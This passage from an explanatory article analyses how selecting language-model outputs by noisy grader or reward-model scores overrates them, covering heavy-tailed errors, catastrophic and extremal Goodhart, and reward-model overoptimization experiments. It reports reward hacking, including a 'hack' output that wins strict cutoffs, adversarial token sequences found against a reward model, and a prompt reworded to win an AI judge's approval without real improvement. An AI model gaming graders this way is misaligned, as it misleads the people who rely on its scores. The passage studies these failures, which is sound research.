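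As in the normal model, scores are too high on average where the distribution slopes downwards, because slightly worse outputs are more common there than slightly better ones. The shortfall is larger where the proportional decline is steeper. At a peak of the distribution the expected shortfall is zero, and where the distribution slopes upwards, scores are too low on average.

Suppose the grader from the opening example, whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, scores 1,000 outputs between 75 and 76 and 900 between 76 and 77. Log f then falls by about 0.105 per point, and multiplying by the error variance of 25 gives an expected shortfall of 2.6 points around a score of 76. This calculation doesn't require knowing how quality is distributed. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, on studies that test huge numbers of genetic variants, calls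 this feature amazing. To estimate the log density, geneticists first divide the range of estimates into intervals of equal width.

The shortfall is hard to estimate at the top of the range, where there may be too few outputs to show how fast the distribution is falling. Researchers usually fit a smooth curve to the log density, so their estimate for the highest scores depends heavily on the curve they choose.

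### Three kinds of tail

For normal quality, log f is a downward parabola whose slope at s is −(s − m)/S². Multiplying by −σ² gives (1 − r)(s − m), the same straight line as before. Other distributions of quality lead to quite different results at high scores:

| Upper tail of quality | Shortfall at a high score s | As the score rises, the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | (1 − r)(s − m) | Grows |
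| Exponential, with density proportional to e^(−q/a) | σ²/a | Stays the same |
| Power law, with density proportional to q^(−α−1) | About σ²(α + 1)/s | Shrinks |

In an exponential tail, the number of outputs falls by the same proportion with each extra point. If σ is 1 and the number halves with each point, the shortfall is 0.69 points at every score in the tail. The doubtful band is then 0.69 points wide at any cutoff in the tail, whereas it widens as the cutoff rises if quality is normally distributed.

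A power law falls more slowly. Exceptional outputs are rare, but a very high score is much more likely to come from exceptional quality than from an enormous normally distributed error. With α = 2 and σ = 1, the expected shortfall is about 0.3 points at a score of 10 and 0.15 at 20. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (2026) applies Tweedie's formula to the horseshoe, a heavy-tailed distribution that statisticians use when they expect most effects to be near zero and a few to be large. There too, the gap between the score and the expected true value shrinks in proportion to 1/s.

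In absolute terms, the shortfall is largest just above the cutoff only if the log density of scores falls fastest there. This is never true when quality is normally distributed, but it is true when the cutoff lies well into a power-law tail. Many real distributions probably combine a dense middle with a long tail. The shortfall then rises with the score to a peak and falls afterwards, so the answer depends on where the cutoff is relative to that peak.

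Differentiating Tweedie's formula shows where the shortfall grows and where it shrinks. The slope of expected quality at s equals the variance of quality among outputs that score s, divided by σ². In the normal model this ratio is r, which is less than 1, so quality rises more slowly than the score and the shortfall grows. The shortfall shrinks only at scores where the variance of quality exceeds σ². That can happen when a score might belong to either an ordinary output with a large positive error or a truly exceptional one. If the noise is normal and equally large for all outputs, expected quality never falls as the score rises, because a variance cannot be negative.

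The claim about false passes is more robust because it holds for any distribution of quality. With this kind of noise, for any two possible qualities, each extra point of score multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by the same factor. A higher score therefore always shifts the odds towards higher quality, so the chance of a false pass is highest at the cutoff.

### Clinical trials, website tests and schools

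Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main result of each of 23,551 randomized medical trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They divided each estimated treatment effect by its standard error, the standard deviation of its noise. The resulting z-value is a score whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its z-value is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, so significance acts as a cutoff.

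The z-values fit a mixture of four normal distributions, all centred on zero. The noise has a known variance of 1, so subtracting 1 from each component's variance gives the distribution of true effects. Its four components have standard deviations of 0.61, 1.42, 2.16 and 5.64 standard errors, and the widest contains only 7% of trials. The normal model applies within each component, with a different reliability for each. The expected true effect at a given z-value is the average of the four components' estimates, weighted by the probability that the trial belongs to each component.

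Their published mixture implies the following for positive z-values:

| z-value | Expected true effect as a share of the estimate | Shortfall, in standard errors | Chance that the true effect is below 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 63% | 0.72 | 78% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.79 | 40% |
| 5 | 85% | 0.73 | 1% |
| 8 | 96% | 0.35 | Under 0.1% |

The relative exaggeration is clearly worst at the cutoff, but the absolute shortfall barely changes between z-values of 1.96 and 5, with a slight peak near 3, and falls by half above 5. The chance of a false pass drops steeply as z increases. Just over half of the significant results in the fitted mixture have z-values below 3, so these results also crowd near the cutoff.

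The shortfall shrinks as the z-value rises because the trial is more likely to belong to the widest component of the fitted mixture, in which nearly all of an estimate is real. That chance is only 4% at a z-value of 1.96 but 91% at 8. Beyond about 9 the calculated shortfall starts to rise again, but this is due more to the mixture's normal extreme tail than to how medical trials behave.

Van Zwet and colleagues report that a just-significant estimate exaggerates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7, the median ratio of estimate to true effect, ignoring sign. Dividing the estimate by the expected true effect gives 1.6. They warn that selective publication probably affects the database, in which case the real exaggeration is greater.

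The effects of changes to websites have even heavier tails. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studies about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, each of which compared users who saw a change with users who did not. It estimates that the true effects follow a power law with tails so heavy that the variance is infinite. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), calculates the expected true effect at different measured effects, using parameters close to the Bing estimates.

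A company that launched changes measuring around 2.4 standard errors or more above zero would find some of its largest shortfalls close to the cutoff, even in absolute terms. At 2.39 standard errors, the measured gain is about 0.054% and the expected gain is 0.01%, a shortfall of 1.94 standard errors. A change that just passed would therefore deliver, on average, less than a fifth of its measured gain. At 3.61 standard errors, the measured gain is 0.081% and the expected gain is 0.05%, so the shortfall is smaller, at 1.38 standard errors. The shortfall is also smaller well below the cutoff. A change that measures 0.47 standard errors above zero has an expected true effect of zero, so its shortfall is 0.47 standard errors.

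Pananos (2026), in *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing*, reports a similar pattern at the software company Datadog, whose default model assumes normally distributed effects with a standard deviation of 5%. He sees large effects more often than that model predicts, sometimes with fairly small standard errors. He proposes using a mixture like the one for clinical trials, which heavily shrinks estimates with small z-values and leaves those with large z-values nearly unchanged.

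Heavy tails are not universal, however. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, analysed how much schools in one North Carolina district raised their students' test scores. The simple normal model worked well, and more flexible methods gained little once the analysis allowed for a link between a middle school's effect and the precision of its estimate. For the 172 elementary school grades, about 81% of an estimate's distance from the average was real. At that rate, the expected exaggeration is largest at the top. It is 0.02 standard deviations of student scores for an estimate one standard deviation above average, and about 0.07 for the highest estimate, which is 0.37.

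Which case best fits a language model's outputs depends on the pool of scores. For proposed changes to a system, the website tests may be the better guide, since Hu and Tang found heavy-tailed true effects in some experiments with rewritten instructions. For ordinary answers from a single model, the normal case is a reasonable first guess, and a developer can check it by plotting the log density of the scores.

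### When some scores are noisier than others

All of these results assume that the size of the noise is known. If σ varies between outputs and the developer doesn't know which scores are noisy, the pattern can change again, because the highest scores come disproportionately from the noisiest gradings.

In the earlier pool, half the prompts have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2. Among outputs scoring 1.41, the cutoff, 48% come from the high-noise prompts, and the expected shortfall is 0.69, or 49% of the score. Among outputs scoring 2.83, 85% come from those prompts, and the expected shortfall is 2.00, or 71% of the score. The claim therefore fails here even in relative terms.

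The chance of a false pass also follows a different pattern, falling from 81% at the cutoff to 67% at a score of 2.5, then rising to 73% at 4.24, where almost every output comes from a high-noise prompt. A developer who applied the band formula with a single average σ would wrongly conclude that scores well above the band were safe.

Treating the groups separately fixes this. A score of 2.83 is a false pass 3% of the time among prompts with σ = 0.5 and 83% of the time among those with σ = 2. Hull and Kolesár do the equivalent for schools by giving each estimate its own standard error. This matters most for the middle schools, where the estimates for low-performing schools were noisier.

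### Holding true quality fixed

So far the comparison has been between outputs with different scores. One can instead compare outputs of different true quality and ask how much each would be overrated if it passed. An output of quality q passes if its noise is at least c − q, so with normal noise its expected shortfall after acceptance is σλ((c − q)/σ), where λ is the function from the average shortfall. In the running example:

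| True quality | Chance of passing | Average score if accepted | Expected shortfall if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8% | 1.74 | 2.74 |
| 0 | 8% | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 34% | 2.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 72% | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 94% | 3.12 | 0.12 |

The worse an output is, the more the grader must overrate it for it to pass. Accepted outputs whose true quality is far below the cutoff therefore have the largest expected shortfalls. Excellent outputs have hardly any, because they pass with almost any grading error.

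Van Zwet and Cator prove the corresponding result for significance tests, where a large estimate in either direction counts as a pass. They show that the smaller the true effect is, the more a significant result overstates it on average. Earlier researchers had shown by simulation that exaggeration is especially severe in weak studies, but this was the first formal proof.

Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that the median trial had only a 13% chance of reaching significance, given its true effect. If such a trial does reach significance, it exaggerates its effect by a factor of about 3 on average. The factor of 1.7 for a just-significant result is lower because it describes a result whose z-value is known but whose true effect is not, and many trials with that z-value had a larger true effect than the median trial.

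This comparison may explain why people expect the largest shortfalls just above the cutoff. A very bad output that passes usually does so narrowly. In the running example, accepted outputs of quality −1 score on average only 0.33 above the cutoff, and their average shortfall of 2.74 is larger than the expected shortfall at any score in the first table. But such outputs are rare even at the cutoff, where fewer than 1% of outputs have a quality of −1 or worse. Most of the others there are mediocre outputs with moderate luck, so the average shortfall at the cutoff is only 0.71.

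## Whether a higher cutoff still buys quality when errors can be extreme

In the normal model, raising the cutoff always improves the accepted outputs, but only because very large errors are so rare. If a grader occasionally makes enormous errors, nearly all the outputs that pass a high cutoff may be ones it greatly overrated.

How often extreme errors occur depends on the tail of the noise distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, far enough out, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and so is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, though the exponential is a borderline case. We now vary the tail of the noise, which we kept normal earlier while varying the tail of quality.

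### Why one part usually explains a very high score

If two independent standard normal quantities add up to 10, a split of 5 and 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0. If the two quantities instead each follow a power law, with density proportional to x⁻⁴ above 1, and add up to 20, a split of 19 and 1 is about 770 times as likely as 10 and 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that with heavy tails, a large sum most likely comes from one extreme value. If only one of the two quantities has a heavy tail, the extreme value is almost always in that one.

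A score is the sum of quality and error, so the same reasoning applies to it. An output that is one point better needs one point less error to reach a given score. How strongly a high score points to high quality therefore depends on how much likelier the smaller error is:

| Error needed without the extra point of quality | Normal error (σ = 1) | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error (density proportional to x⁻⁴) |
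|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 times likelier | 2.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 13,000 times | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 290 million times | 2.7 times | 1.2 times |

As the score rises, the evidence for quality grows without limit if errors are normal, stays the same if they are exponential, and fades to almost nothing if they follow a power law. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect on expected quality when quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. As the score rises, expected quality climbs to its maximum under normal errors, levels off below the maximum under exponential errors, and returns to the average of all outputs under power-law errors.

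### A glitch in one grading out of a thousand

Even very rare extreme errors can account for most of the outputs that pass a high cutoff. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the grader's ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the grader also adds 10 points to one in 1,000 outputs, regardless of quality.

| Cutoff | Acceptance rate | Glitches among accepted outputs | Mean score | Mean quality | Mean quality if there were no glitches |
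|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8% | 3% | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.46% | 22% | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.12% | 85% | 9.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.10% | Over 99% | 10.0 | 0.02 | 4.2 |

Mean quality peaks at about 2.2, with a cutoff near 2.7, and then falls sharply. Raising the cutoff quickly removes ordinary outputs but few of the glitches, because nearly all glitches score above 6. At a cutoff of 5, the accepted outputs are almost a random sample of everything the model produced.

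This is hard to detect from statistics for the whole pool. The glitches raise the average error by only 0.01 points and lower the reliability from 0.80 to 0.74. A developer who multiplied the mean accepted score at a cutoff of 5 by 0.74 would predict a mean quality of about 7.4, but the actual mean is 0.02.

The glitches affect good and bad outputs equally often, so they are still independent noise and the loss is regressional. Someone who knew the distribution of the errors could have calculated the whole table in advance. A second grading would also expose almost all of the glitches, because it would glitch only once in 1,000 times. Errors that depend on something unusual about an output would recur in the second grading, so it would miss them.

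Making the glitches much rarer only modestly raises the cutoff at which quality collapses. At the original rate, glitches make up half of the accepted outputs at a cutoff of about 3.5. If they happened once in a million outputs, that cutoff would be 5.3. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if quality is bounded and even a tiny share of the errors comes from a power law, expected quality returns to the average as scores become extreme.

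A glitch of exactly 10 points is not strictly heavy-tailed, so at very high cutoffs selection again favors better outputs among the glitched ones. A cutoff of 12 gives a mean quality of about 2.0, similar to a cutoff of 2, but the developer would have to examine about 27,000 outputs for each one accepted, instead of 26.

Between the ordinary scores and the bulk of the glitches, a higher score can even mean lower expected quality. An output that scores 7 is almost certainly a glitch whose quality and ordinary noise add up to −3, so its expected quality is −2.4. With normal noise of constant size, expected quality never falls as the score rises. Gui and colleagues show that independent errors guarantee this for every distribution of quality exactly when their log density never bends upwards. Normal and exponential errors meet this condition, but heavy-tailed errors do not.

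### Two theorems about rising thresholds

Kwa and colleagues prove what happens when every output scoring above a threshold is accepted and the threshold rises without limit. They suggest that this could describe an agent that picks randomly among acceptable actions, which is also the setting of the satisficer's curse. Both theorems assume the error is independent of quality.

In the first theorem, the error is heavy-tailed, and the average quality of accepted outputs falls back to the average of all outputs. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, since the end result is no better than not selecting at all. The theorem has three conditions:

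- Quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two independent errors add up to more than some very high level, it is nearly always because one of them exceeded that level by itself.
- Quality has a much lighter tail than the error. Quality is less likely than the error to exceed a high threshold t, by a factor that grows faster than t itself.

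The proof divides the accepted outputs by quality. Those with extremely low quality contribute little, because they are rare and need an even larger error than the rest to pass. Outputs with quality close to the threshold are also rare among those accepted, because an output is much more likely to pass through extreme error than through extreme quality. Few accepted outputs combine fairly high quality with a fairly large error, because under heavy tails a large sum seldom arises that way. Most therefore have ordinary quality and pass because of an enormous error. At a high threshold, the error's tail is so flat that a slightly better output has almost no advantage over a slightly worse one, so the accepted outputs have the same mix of quality as the whole pool.

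In the second theorem, average accepted quality rises without limit as the cutoff rises, provided the error is light-tailed and quality has a finite average and no upper bound. Light-tailed here means that the chance of the error exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of it exceeding t, goes to zero as t grows. A normal error meets this condition, but an exponential error does not, because the ratio is constant. An exponential error does not meet the first theorem's conditions either.

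Neither theorem gives the cutoff above which its limit is a good approximation. When errors follow a power law, the quality of selected outputs can fall slowly towards the average as the cutoff rises. Gui and colleagues find that, for bounded quality, the remaining advantage shrinks in proportion to one over the score. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error density is proportional to x⁻⁴, an output scoring 20 is still about 0.2 points better than average, and one scoring 100 is about 0.04 points better. A developer could therefore gain a lot by stopping at a moderate cutoff, even if the grader's selections are no better than average in the limit.

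### Does the score still rank the best outputs?

A second way to judge a cutoff is by whether score and quality are still correlated among the outputs that pass. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how this correlation changes as selection becomes stricter. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to zero, so that pushing the score higher is useless, and a strong one if it becomes negative, so that pushing the score higher is harmful.

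With normal quality and normal errors, the correlation between score and quality falls toward zero very slowly as the cutoff rises. In the running example, where both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs, 0.41 among the top 16%, 0.26 among the top 0.13%, and 0.19 among the top one in a million. Much of the initial drop happens because the accepted scores lie close together. Mean quality keeps rising with the cutoff, so a weaker correlation is not in itself a reason to lower it.

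If errors are exponential and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising the cutoff above 1 doesn't change the mean quality of the outputs that pass. Among those outputs, the correlation between quality and reward is exactly zero. If the error averages 0.1, for example, about 10% of outputs reach a cutoff of 1, and their mean quality is 0.90. Every higher cutoff also gives a mean of 0.90 but discards more outputs.

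With power-law errors and the same bounded goal, the correlation among top scorers becomes negative as the cutoff rises, then returns to zero. Mean quality first rises, then drops sharply back to its level without selection. The correlation turns negative because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the threshold. Suppose the error density is proportional to x⁻⁴ and the cutoff is 10. An output of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and scores 14.5 on average if it does. An output of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, and scores 15 on average if it passes. With normal errors, by contrast, better outputs score higher on average among those that pass.

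If the goal also follows a power law, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1 when the goal has the heavier tail and becomes negative when the error does.

From these results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb that the smallest safe share of outputs to select is about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal over all outputs. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than roughly the top half could be counterproductive. This rule seems too cautious. In the glitch example, the smallest safe share under the rule would be about 59%, but mean quality continues to improve until the cutoff accepts fewer than 1% of outputs. No rule that uses only the overall correlation can work in general, because that correlation does not determine the tails.

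In their numerical results for log-normal errors, mean quality rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the computations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, mean quality must eventually return to the average, because a log-normal error and a bounded goal meet the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' first theorem.

### When the size of the error depends on quality

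Selection can make outputs worse than random ones only if the error depends on quality. If the two are independent, the worst outcome is a return to average quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a heavier tail for worse outputs. As the cutoff rises, the average quality of accepted outputs falls without limit.

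*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines two kinds of dependence between quality and error. In the first, the two are jointly normal, and quality varies more than error. The overall pattern is then the same as under independence. Mean quality rises without limit while the correlation among top scorers goes to zero, which the paper calls benign Goodhart.

In their second case, quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the error has a power-law tail, and low quality makes large errors more likely. Here, raising the cutoff eventually drives mean quality toward zero, its lowest possible value. At high enough cutoffs, mean quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because in this construction a lighter tail links very large errors more closely to very low quality. With a smallest possible error of 1 and a cutoff of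 100, mean quality is about 0.0001 if the error density is proportional to x⁻³, and about 0.00000001 if it is proportional to x⁻⁵.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "strong" only when the goal goes to its minimum, as it does here. They class independent power-law errors with a light-tailed goal as weak, although the 2024 paper classes the same kind of case as strong.

Even when errors are normally distributed, a higher cutoff can lower quality if the spread of the errors depends on quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse answers that are either right or wrong. If scores in both groups are normally distributed but vary more among wrong answers, most answers with high enough scores are wrong, even when right answers score higher on average. Suppose half the answers are right, with scores that average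 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.5. A cutoff of 1 raises the share of right answers from 50% to 66%, but the share is 26% at a cutoff of 4 and 1% at a cutoff of 6.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample to show how much their second theorem depends on independence. Quality is standard normal, and the score is exact except for outputs of quality between −1 and 1, which receive a large normal error. As the threshold rises, mean accepted quality goes to 1, not to zero as they state, because the noisy outputs that pass a high threshold are mostly those with quality near 1. With either limit, nearly all accepted outputs come from the middle range, and selection misses the better ones.

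### What the scores of actual reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Starling also scored 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores for random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the written responses. The Hill estimator, which measures how quickly values become rarer in the tail, should stabilize if a distribution has a power-law tail, but it did not for the written responses. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but random text is far from what a language model would normally produce.

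Since random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses. Llama would produce that sequence with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so it poses no threat to someone filtering ordinary samples.

These results are good evidence that moderate cutoffs were safe from heavy tails with those two models, but much weaker evidence about strict cutoffs. A sample of 16,000 has only about a 15% chance of containing a glitch that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, yet outputs with that glitch could make up most of the accepted pool at a cutoff that almost no others reach. Gui and colleagues prove that no test with a limited number of candidates can rule out a later decline. The sampling tests also measured the distribution of scores, which is only indirect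 evidence about the errors.

When answers are either right or wrong, the spread of scores within each group is all noise, so it gives a more direct measure of the errors. Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and an answering model. For one combination of model and problem set, they tested which distributions fit the scores. With the reward model RAMO, a normal distribution passed the test for correct answers on 47% of problems. Allowing heavier tails raised this only to 53%, while allowing skew raised it to 74%. Skew therefore seems to matter more than heavy tails in these scores.

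More worrying, the noise depended on whether an answer was correct. Right answers scored higher on average in every reported group, but for five of the six reward models, wrong answers had more variable scores in every group. In about 71% of individual cases, right answers had the higher average and wrong answers the larger spread. If scores are normally distributed, this combination eventually makes selection fail as the cutoff rises.

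Selection still helped overall. With one of the smaller reward models, accuracy rose from 32.6% when choosing the highest-scoring of 32 responses to 37.3% when choosing from 8,192. On the subset of problems where the researchers found reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. That subset exaggerates the danger because it consists of problems that showed a decline, but the average over all problems hides the danger.

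Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 responses per question. They compared the correctness of the top-scoring eighth of responses with the average for the same question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth was at least as good as average. All six failures were in programming, and one involved a Starling 7B model. Choosing that model's highest-scoring program out of 32 lowered correctness by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. The top eighth is not an extreme tail, so the model's failure there must come from how its errors relate to quality. A reward model from the same family had looked light-tailed in the 2024 tests, which illustrates that a light tail guarantees little by itself.

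Some studies of heavy-tailed rewards have had to create the heavy tails themselves. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built heavy tails into the scores for some experiments and searched for token sequences that attack the reward model in others. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate tails from ordinary samples, but they rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1. They call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, so their measurements can't be used to answer the question here.

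### Clipping the score

Limiting scores to a fixed range rules out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart when a system is trained to maximise its average reward, because a few enormous rewards can no longer make up for ordinary performance everywhere else.

Clipping scores at a limit doesn't change which outputs pass a cutoff below that limit, because acceptance depends only on whether the score reaches the cutoff. Suppose the developer in the glitch example uses a cutoff of 4 and clips every score above 5 down to 5. The same outputs pass, and their mean quality is still 0.5. Their mean score drops from 9.2 to 4.9, which roughly halves the shortfall. The clipped scores look more plausible, so the problem may be harder to notice.

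Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring output, uses only the ranking of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the ranking also leaves its choice unchanged. Clipping can create ties at the limit. If the system breaks them at random, a glitch is no longer automatically chosen over an excellent output that also reaches the limit, but the two are equally likely to be chosen.

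Clipping is more useful before several gradings are averaged than after. If one of four gradings of a mediocre output is wrongly 10 and the other three are near zero, the average is about 2.5. Clipping each grading at 4 first lowers the average to about 1, which is below every cutoff in the example.

Rejecting very high scores would work better in the glitch example than clipping them. If the developer accepted only scores between 4 and 6, mean quality would be 3.4, the same as without glitches. But to set the upper limit, the developer must know how high genuine scores can go. If true quality is itself heavy-tailed, an upper limit discards the best outputs along with the glitches, and clipping makes the best outputs indistinguishable from good ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where returns are heavy-tailed and the agent should take huge gains and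 losses into account. Clipping its rewards would remove its incentive to do so.

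## When the highest scores come from a different kind of output

In extremal Goodhart, the grader's error depends on what the output is like, unlike a random glitch, which can affect any output. Developers fit a grader to ordinary outputs, and a strict cutoff then selects outputs that differ from them. The rule the grader learned may not hold for those outputs.

### A rule that stops working

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model can learn to always reward length, even when it no longer helps. The OpenAI researchers had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

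Suppose answer lengths follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average. Quality equals length up to 2, then falls by one point for each extra unit of length. The grader was trained only on answers shorter than 2, so it gives every answer a score equal to its length, with no random error.

| Cutoff | Acceptance rate | Accepted answers longer than 2 | Mean score | Mean quality | Shortfall |
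|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 14% | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.11 |
| 1.73 | 4.2% | 54% | 2.14 | 1.73 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 100% | 2.37 | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 100% | 3.28 | 0.72 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 100% | 4.23 | −0.23 | 4.45 |

This grader gives 97.7% of answers exactly the right score, and its scores have a 0.99 correlation with quality. But the answers accepted at a cutoff of 4 are worse than a random sample.

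Mean quality peaks at a cutoff of 1.73, below the length at which the grader starts to fail. Raising the cutoff slightly removes the outputs that score right at it. Above 1.73, these outputs are better than the average accepted output, because overlong outputs also pass and lower the average, so removing them reduces mean quality. With any grader, mean quality peaks where the outputs right at the cutoff are as good as the average of everything above it.

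Grading the outputs again with a second reward model trained on the same kind of answers would not help, because it would learn the same rule and give the same scores. A developer who estimated reliability from the two models' agreement would predict no shortfall at any cutoff.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has just three possible outputs:

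| Output | Share of all outputs | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Across all outputs, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88. A cutoff of 0.60 raises mean quality from 0.74 to 0.88, but a cutoff of 0.63 lowers it to 0.4 because only the hack passes. Best-of-n sampling returns the hack whenever it appears in the group. With n = 35, this happens just over half the time.

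Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In the regressional case, the error is ordinary noise, and the developer has seen enough outputs like the accepted ones to estimate how much to discount their scores. A Bayesian correction could in principle handle the extremal case too, but only if its assumptions account for what happens outside the range of outputs the developer has seen.

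Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a grader can make large systematic errors on outputs close to ordinary ones, not only on unfamiliar ones. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

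### The 2022 experiments with gold and proxy reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied how very strong selection affects quality. This required far more evaluations than people could affordably provide, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as a gold standard in place of human judgment. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured the gold reward of the selected answers.

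They used best-of-n sampling to pick the answer with the highest proxy score from up to 60,000. They also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model to produce answers with high proxy scores.

The paper measures the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Selection multiplies each output's probability by some factor, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs. A cutoff that accepts a share a of outputs multiplies the probability of each accepted output by 1/a, so its divergence is log(1/a). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 when n is 60,000. A cutoff with the same divergence would accept one output in 22,000.

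With d as the square root of the divergence, and gold reward measured from its average without selection, two curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β), then falls, and would return to its starting level at α/β. The researchers chose the curve's form from results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

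Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward declined less. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower gold reward. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55.

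### Why ordinary noise cannot explain the fall

If quality and noise are independent and normal, expected quality rises linearly with the score. In the experiments, gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy score increased, so such noise cannot fully explain the results. The paper concludes that either the noise had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can also make quality rise and then fall, but only back to the unselected average. The best-of-n curve drops below that average once d exceeds α/β. If gold reward followed the curve that far, the errors could not be independent of quality, whatever their distribution.

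The researchers expected extremal Goodhart to cause most of the decline. Proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, so they interpreted the difference between that slope and α as the regressional loss and attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, the shortfall has a regressional part proportional to d and an extremal part equal to βd². At the peak of the best-of-n curve, the extremal part equals the net gain in gold reward.

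This interpretation is plausible, but the curves do not measure the two effects directly. They describe average rewards and do not identify which answers the proxy misjudged or why. The researchers also failed to find a good fit for the proxy scores, and a straight line did not work well for best-of-n, which weakens the interpretation of α in particular. Larger proxies may have a smaller β because they cope better with unfamiliar answers, but the curves do not prove this.

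The experiments also leave out any difference between the gold model and what people want. A flaw shared by the gold and proxy models would raise both rewards, so the results could understate the problem.

### How much selection the training data can support

Aouad and colleagues used this design again in September 2026, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

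Their theory puts two limits on what selection can achieve. With τ as the standard deviation of true quality, K as the permitted KL divergence and M as the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, the gain in quality is at most

τ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

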